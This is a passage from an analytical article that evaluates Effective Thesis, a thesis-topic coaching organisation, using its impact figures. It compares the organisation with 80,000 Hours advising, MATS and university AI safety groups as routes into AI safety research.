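Stephen Casper, a PhD student in AI safety at MIT, was already interested in how neural networks fail when he contacted Effective Thesis about his undergraduate thesis. He said in an interview with the organisation that the most valuable thing it did was connect him with a few people, whom he could later ask for comments on his proposal.

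This poses a problem for Effective Thesis's theory of change, which depends on topic choice being an unusually good moment to redirect a career. If students mostly need introductions, the thesis may just be what prompts them to ask, and an introduction might have helped as much a year earlier or later. It would also matter less whether students stick with their early topics, and more whether their new contacts lead to a supervisor, a job or a place on a research programme.

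The high-impact cases fit the original theory better. Of the 15 new cases in 2022, eight mentioned help with a topic or research direction, eight mentioned internships, jobs or other research opportunities, and four mentioned funding. So topic choice may matter most to the small group who account for most of the impact. However, staff selected those cases and may have looked harder for changes of topic because the theory predicts them.

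Results for the other services also favour opportunities over topics. About half of the 47 newsletter readers who replied had used an opportunity listed in it, and 67% of respondents said the newsletter was the only place they had heard of most of the listed opportunities. Only two of the 25 supervisor database users who replied had found a supervisor or mentor there. However, the database had an unplanned use for organisers of several research training programmes, who found 5–30% of the mentors they needed in it.

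### Since 2022

Effective Thesis planned to repeat the evaluation every 12 months but does not seem to have published another. On its current mission page, it instead reports more than 2,000 students supported, 500 coached and 165 expert advisers, in over 30 countries. It doesn't define "supported", which could mean anything from a newsletter subscription to months of mentoring.

In an EA Forum comment from the *Effective Thesis* account, the organisation's director from July 2023 to August 2024 wrote on its behalf that its resources and coaching had influenced at least 200 theses on pressing problems. He did not explain how he had counted them or what "influenced" meant.

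Effective Thesis's success stories page lists about 20 theses, including Casper's and two others on AI alignment or governance. For almost all of them, it gives the title and a sentence about the subject, but not what the author did next. This omission is strange because the organisation mainly aims to influence careers.

The newest figure is from 2026, when Effective Thesis reported that the Accelerator's previous cohort had rated their likelihood of recommending the programme at 9.5 out of 10. Effective Thesis didn't say how many people were in the cohort or how many answered. The participants evidently liked the programme, but their rating can't show whether any of them chose a different topic because of it, or whether the new topic was better.

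Effective Thesis could learn more about its influence without much difficulty. It asks Accelerator participants to arrive with a topic or area of interest, and they leave with a thesis proposal, so staff could publish how many changed direction in between. If the programme had more suitable applicants than places, staff could also choose among them by lottery and ask everyone a year later what they were researching. With 150 people in each group, they could reliably detect only differences of about 15 percentage points or more. But they could easily detect an effect as large as the 2022 estimate implies, which is that Effective Thesis changed the paths of almost half the people who applied.

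## How it compares with career advising, research programmes and university groups

In an article for Effective Thesis in June 2020, Janků listed the ways he knew of to influence which research gets done. Funders can pay for work in a promising direction, he wrote, but may find few researchers already working on it. He thought a dedicated research organisation was the safest way to get good work on a given question, but hard to scale. Workshops such as AI Safety Camp give people research experience and contacts, and prizes can reward a well-chosen thesis. The Research Scholars Programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave researchers mentors and time to explore.

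Effective Thesis told students which research directions looked most valuable and encouraged them to pursue one. Janků acknowledged that this did not help anyone carry out the research, since the project offered neither supervision nor money. He thought this was acceptable because governments fund most researchers and leave them fairly free to choose their topics.

Since 2020, Effective Thesis has added an award and a mentored Fellowship, so it now overlaps much more with other programmes.

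### Three other ways into AI safety

80,000 Hours' advising is the closest to Effective Thesis's original coaching. Its page *Free, personalised, and impact-focused career advising* describes a free video call in which an adviser talks through someone's options, suggests next steps and introduces them to experts or hiring managers. The call covers the person's whole career, of which a thesis may be only a small part.

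In April 2025, 80,000 Hours narrowed its focus to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work). It thought AI companies might plausibly build AGI within a decade and that few people were working on the risks (*We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, 2025). By May 2026, its advisers were talking to people who mostly wanted to work on AI safety, according to *Open position*, a job advertisement for more advisers.

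Getting an advising call with 80,000 Hours has become harder. It received 909 applications in 2020 and held 284 calls, or about one for every three applications. In 2024 it received 9,444 and held 1,317, or about one for every seven. It then raised its bar again, which cut the number of calls by about 20%.

MATS, formerly called SERI MATS, is a research programme that pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with mentors. Its autumn 2026 fellowship ran from 28 September to 4 December in Berkeley and London. It offered each fellow housing, meals, a stipend of $5,000 a month and $8,000 a month for computing. The stipend and computing come to about $30,000 per person, so Effective Thesis's total spending in 2021–22 would have covered these two items for about five fellows.

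Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, wrote around the end of 2024 that its 12 or so Australian participants made up about 4% of all alumni, which implies a total of roughly 300. Over 80% of alumni go on to work in AI safety, according to *MATS Autumn 2026*, a listing on a third-party site. That share is high, but MATS selects people who already want to do this work, and some would have entered the field without it.

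University AI safety groups vary more. Verdun's *mentorship* page describes a Harvard group where he mentors students on research projects and an MIT group where he teaches ARENA, a technical AI safety course. DAISI, at Durham University, offers one-to-one advice on projects and research questions, according to its *AI Safety Project Support*.

| | Effective Thesis | 80,000 Hours advising | MATS | University AI safety groups |
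|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career stage | Bachelor's to PhD students, some recent graduates | Students to senior professionals | Many career stages | Undergraduate and graduate students |
| Entry bar | Application; for the Fellowship, also a test task and interviews | About one call per seven applications in 2024 | Selective; applicants must suit a mentor | Varies; Durham invites any interested student to get in touch |
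| Length | One or more calls, 8 weeks, or 2–3 months part-time | Usually one call | 10 weeks, with a possible extension | Open-ended, alongside a degree |
| Money | Usually none | Occasional small grants | $5,000 a month, plus computing, housing and meals | Varies; Durham points students to funders |
| Mentoring | Staff advice and introductions; a project mentor in the Fellowship | An adviser and introductions | An established researcher | Other students, and researchers in some groups |
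| Cause areas | AI safety, global health, animal welfare, biosecurity and others | Largely AI safety | Mainly AI safety | AI safety |
| Output | A thesis proposal or a thesis | Next steps for a career | A research project | Skills, contacts and sometimes a project |

### One mathematics student, four kinds of help

Suppose a master's student in mathematics has read a few articles about alignment, likes the subject, and has to choose a thesis topic within a few months.

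If her university has an AI safety group, that is the easiest place to start. She could take a course there and find out whether she enjoys the work without committing much time. Durham's group would also discuss possible research questions with her and give her lists of open problems. But student organisers usually can't supervise a mathematics thesis.

80,000 Hours could help a student with the bigger decision of whether to work on alignment at all. It advises students, including those without a firm plan, but it looks for people who already know its basic ideas, so a student who has read only a few articles may not get a call. If it turns her down, she can use its AI adviser, which requires no application. *AI Uplift for Careers* (Addison, Luca and Cheng, 2026) reports that the AI adviser's average rating was 6.0 out of 7 across 911 responses, almost the same as the 6.03 for human calls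 in 2024. However, the chatbot asks for a rating after its fourth message, before anyone can have acted on its advice.

Effective Thesis would start with her thesis. Its staff could help her narrow down a topic in a single call or monthly calls. They might also introduce her to Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) who, according to Effective Thesis' *Key Services*, advises mathematics students on alignment. If she were still unsure about alignment, she could spend eight weeks in the Accelerator comparing it with other fields.

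The Fellowship might suit her less. In 2025 Effective Thesis offered AI projects on nuclear risk, geopolitics and the governance of computing power, none of which obviously needs a mathematician. She could ask to propose her own topic, but she would probably be unpaid and might still have to find a supervisor at her university.

MATS would give her the most support, but it would take her away from her university for ten weeks in the middle of the autumn term. She would also need to suit a particular mentor, because Kidd said that MATS chose participants to fit established mentors' preferences rather than for their original research ideas. Kidd added that it mostly taught scientific skills rather than how to find new questions. MATS is therefore a poor place to work out what to research, though a good thesis on alignment could help her get in later.

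Effective Thesis introduced Stephen Casper to researchers when he was planning his undergraduate thesis. He is now an assistant professor at Harvard and, according to MATS's *Stephen Casper (Cas)*, mentors MATS fellows on technical safeguards and AI governance.

### How much of its work concerns AI safety

AI safety has long been one of Effective Thesis's main subjects. In 2019, 37% of applicants with known interests chose technical AI safety or AI governance, assuming nobody chose both. Among that year's best cases, though, Effective Thesis found more interest in global priorities research and animal welfare.

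AI made up a larger share of the Fellowship in 2025. *Effective Thesis Specialist Fellowship* advertised six projects, three of them on AI. The others were on preventing intimate partner violence in East Africa, preventing violence in Colombia, and evaluating research.

All three AI projects concerned governance or coordination between countries rather than technical safety. Of the 21 fellows that Effective Thesis currently lists, two study mathematics, none study computer science, and many study economics, international relations, philosophy or health. A student in one of these last four subjects may find it easier to get a suitable AI project through Effective Thesis than the mathematics student would.

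Other parts of the organisation show some technical interest. Its advertised research areas include testing alignment techniques, and seven of the nine campus directors mention AI in their profiles on its website. One director is president of AI Safety Manchester and has studied how well people can monitor the written reasoning of open-source language models. In August 2024 the organisation was also building an *AI Safety research questions database* for students, which includes the question of whether open-source AI is more like ordinary software or nuclear weapons.

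### Whether it reaches newcomers

Janků argued in 2020 that Effective Thesis should focus on people outside EA or on its edges, because committed members could often get equally good advice from people they knew. But in 2022 Effective Thesis found that about 60% of its users were already considerably engaged with EA when they applied, meaning they had spent significant time on its content and community. At least half of the coaching applicants had heard of the organisation through EA channels, including 80,000 Hours and local groups. Effective Thesis concluded that it was mainly acting as an internal service for the EA community.

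Still, roughly 100 of the 294 coaching applicants that year had little or no previous contact with EA. An earlier applicant, an American studying law in Beijing, had not heard of EA before. He credited Effective Thesis with getting him involved and helping him choose a topic, how European data protection law had influenced China's.

Effective Thesis was better at reaching countries with fewer people in EA. Only 45% of its coaching applicants came from the five countries with the most people in EA, compared with 69% of the EA community. Some of the 60% who were engaged with EA may still have been new to AI safety, but Effective Thesis didn't report how many.

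Its newer programmes may have the same difficulty. Effective Thesis tells Accelerator applicants that a basic understanding of EA is helpful, and its campus directors probably find some participants through the EA and AI safety groups they help run. But the directors include organisers in Nigeria and Uganda, where students may have few other places to get this kind of advice.

### How the programmes feed one another

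Effective Thesis can also help students who already know about EA find their next opportunity. Some readers of its newsletter got into the SERI or CHERI fellowships, summer research programmes that began at Stanford and in Switzerland. Organisers of SERI, CHERI and CERI, a similar programme in Cambridge, were among those who found mentors in its supervisor database. By 2022 Effective Thesis was testing workshops with these programmes' fellows, including one on how to make the reasoning behind research clear.

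Help of this kind continues at CHIRP, an eight-week research programme in Cambridge. Christine Tan, presumably the Effective Thesis director, leads a session there on what makes a project high-impact.

Other organisations also send students to Effective Thesis. In a guide from autumn 2025, DAISI recommends it for thesis advice and highlights the chance to talk to a working alignment researcher. DAISI refers students to 80,000 Hours for opportunities beyond the thesis, and mentions the MATS and ERA fellowships as possible career steps. It evidently regards these services as complementary, even though it also offers advice on research questions itself. It is not known how many Durham students have followed the recommendation.

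### Whether other programmes made it change

Effective Thesis moved from coaching to fixed programmes while other organisations were expanding, so it is natural to suspect a connection.

Janků wrote in his 2022 plan for an internship programme that it would in effect be a research fellowship like those of SERI, CERI and CHERI, but would probably cover more than existential risks. He also cited student demand: when Effective Thesis asked students which research opportunities they wanted more of, the most common answer was internships.

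There was no sign at that point that rivals were taking its students, as coaching applications had risen by 69% in a year, from 174 to 294. Effective Thesis listed crowding out similar initiatives among the ways it might do harm.

Effective Thesis launched its Fellowship only in 2025. By then MATS had perhaps 300 alumni, and applications for 80,000 Hours advising had grown from 5,663 in 2022 to 9,444 in 2024. Smaller programmes were also maturing. Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* advertises the programme's seventh cohort. 80,000 Hours announced its shift towards AGI in April 2025, and Effective Thesis was taking Fellowship applications by July.

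But these dates fit other explanations equally well. Between 2022 and 2025, Effective Thesis also lost staff and changed directors more than once. A small team may find it easier to run cohorts with outside mentors than to coach hundreds of students individually, and a new director may have had different ideas.

Effective Thesis split its six 2025 projects evenly between AI and other subjects, so they don't show whether larger AI safety programmes had driven it out of their field or it was following the growth of AI safety. In the first case it would probably have offered few AI projects, and in the second it might have dropped the other subjects. The only reason it gave for wanting such a programme was student demand, and it gave that reason three years before the launch.

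### Redundant, or useful to students with no other offer

For a student who already wants to work on AI safety, Effective Thesis may now be redundant. She can get free advice from 80,000 Hours or AI Safety Quest, a volunteer organisation that also appears in *Advisors*, a March 2026 list of people who offer guidance calls. If she wants research experience, MATS is paid, while the Fellowship is usually unpaid. Some other AI safety fellowships share the Fellowship's part-time, remote format.

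Students in general may already be well served. In August 2026 Coefficient Giving, a large funder of EA causes, announced about $13 million for 28 organisations that help people into high-impact careers. It had wanted to focus on mid-career and senior professionals because it judged that much of the existing support "skews toward students" (*Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP*, 2026). That judgement covers all cause areas, though, and doesn't show that any of the programmes for students help with a thesis.

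On his page as a grantmaker, in about early 2025, Kidd invited proposals for a service like Effective Thesis, but only for AI safety, that would advise people about to start a PhD on their topic and supervisor. This suggests that a general service wasn't meeting the field's needs. But it also supports Effective Thesis's basic idea, because Kidd helps run one of the best-known research programmes in AI safety and still thought students needed help with this choice.

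Effective Thesis could be most useful to students who stay in university and aren't accepted for career advising or a research programme. There must be many of them, since 80,000 Hours had four advisers at the end of 2025 and planned roughly 300 calls for the following quarter, according to its *Half-year update*. Students whom 80,000 Hours turns down or no MATS mentor picks still have to write a thesis, and they can write it on AI safety.

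How much Effective Thesis helps AI safety depends on how well other programmes select people. If a few researchers account for most of the impact, and MATS and 80,000 Hours find nearly all of them, Effective Thesis will mostly help people who contribute much less. But neither organisation selects purely on promise. MATS looks for a fit with particular mentors, and 80,000 Hours tells unsuccessful applicants that its decision can depend on whether an adviser knows of a suitable role. Some strong students will therefore miss out, especially those with unusual ideas or little contact with the field.

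Effective Thesis's wide range of subjects may also have become more important since 2025. 80,000 Hours now spends somewhat less time on job listings in global health, climate change and animal welfare, and relies more on other organisations to judge them. Its AI adviser will help someone find work in animal welfare, but will bring up AI safety if asked which problem to choose, according to Addison and colleagues. The mathematics student may not need Effective Thesis if she has already settled on alignment, but she has more reason to use it if she is still deciding between alignment and, say, modelling pandemics.
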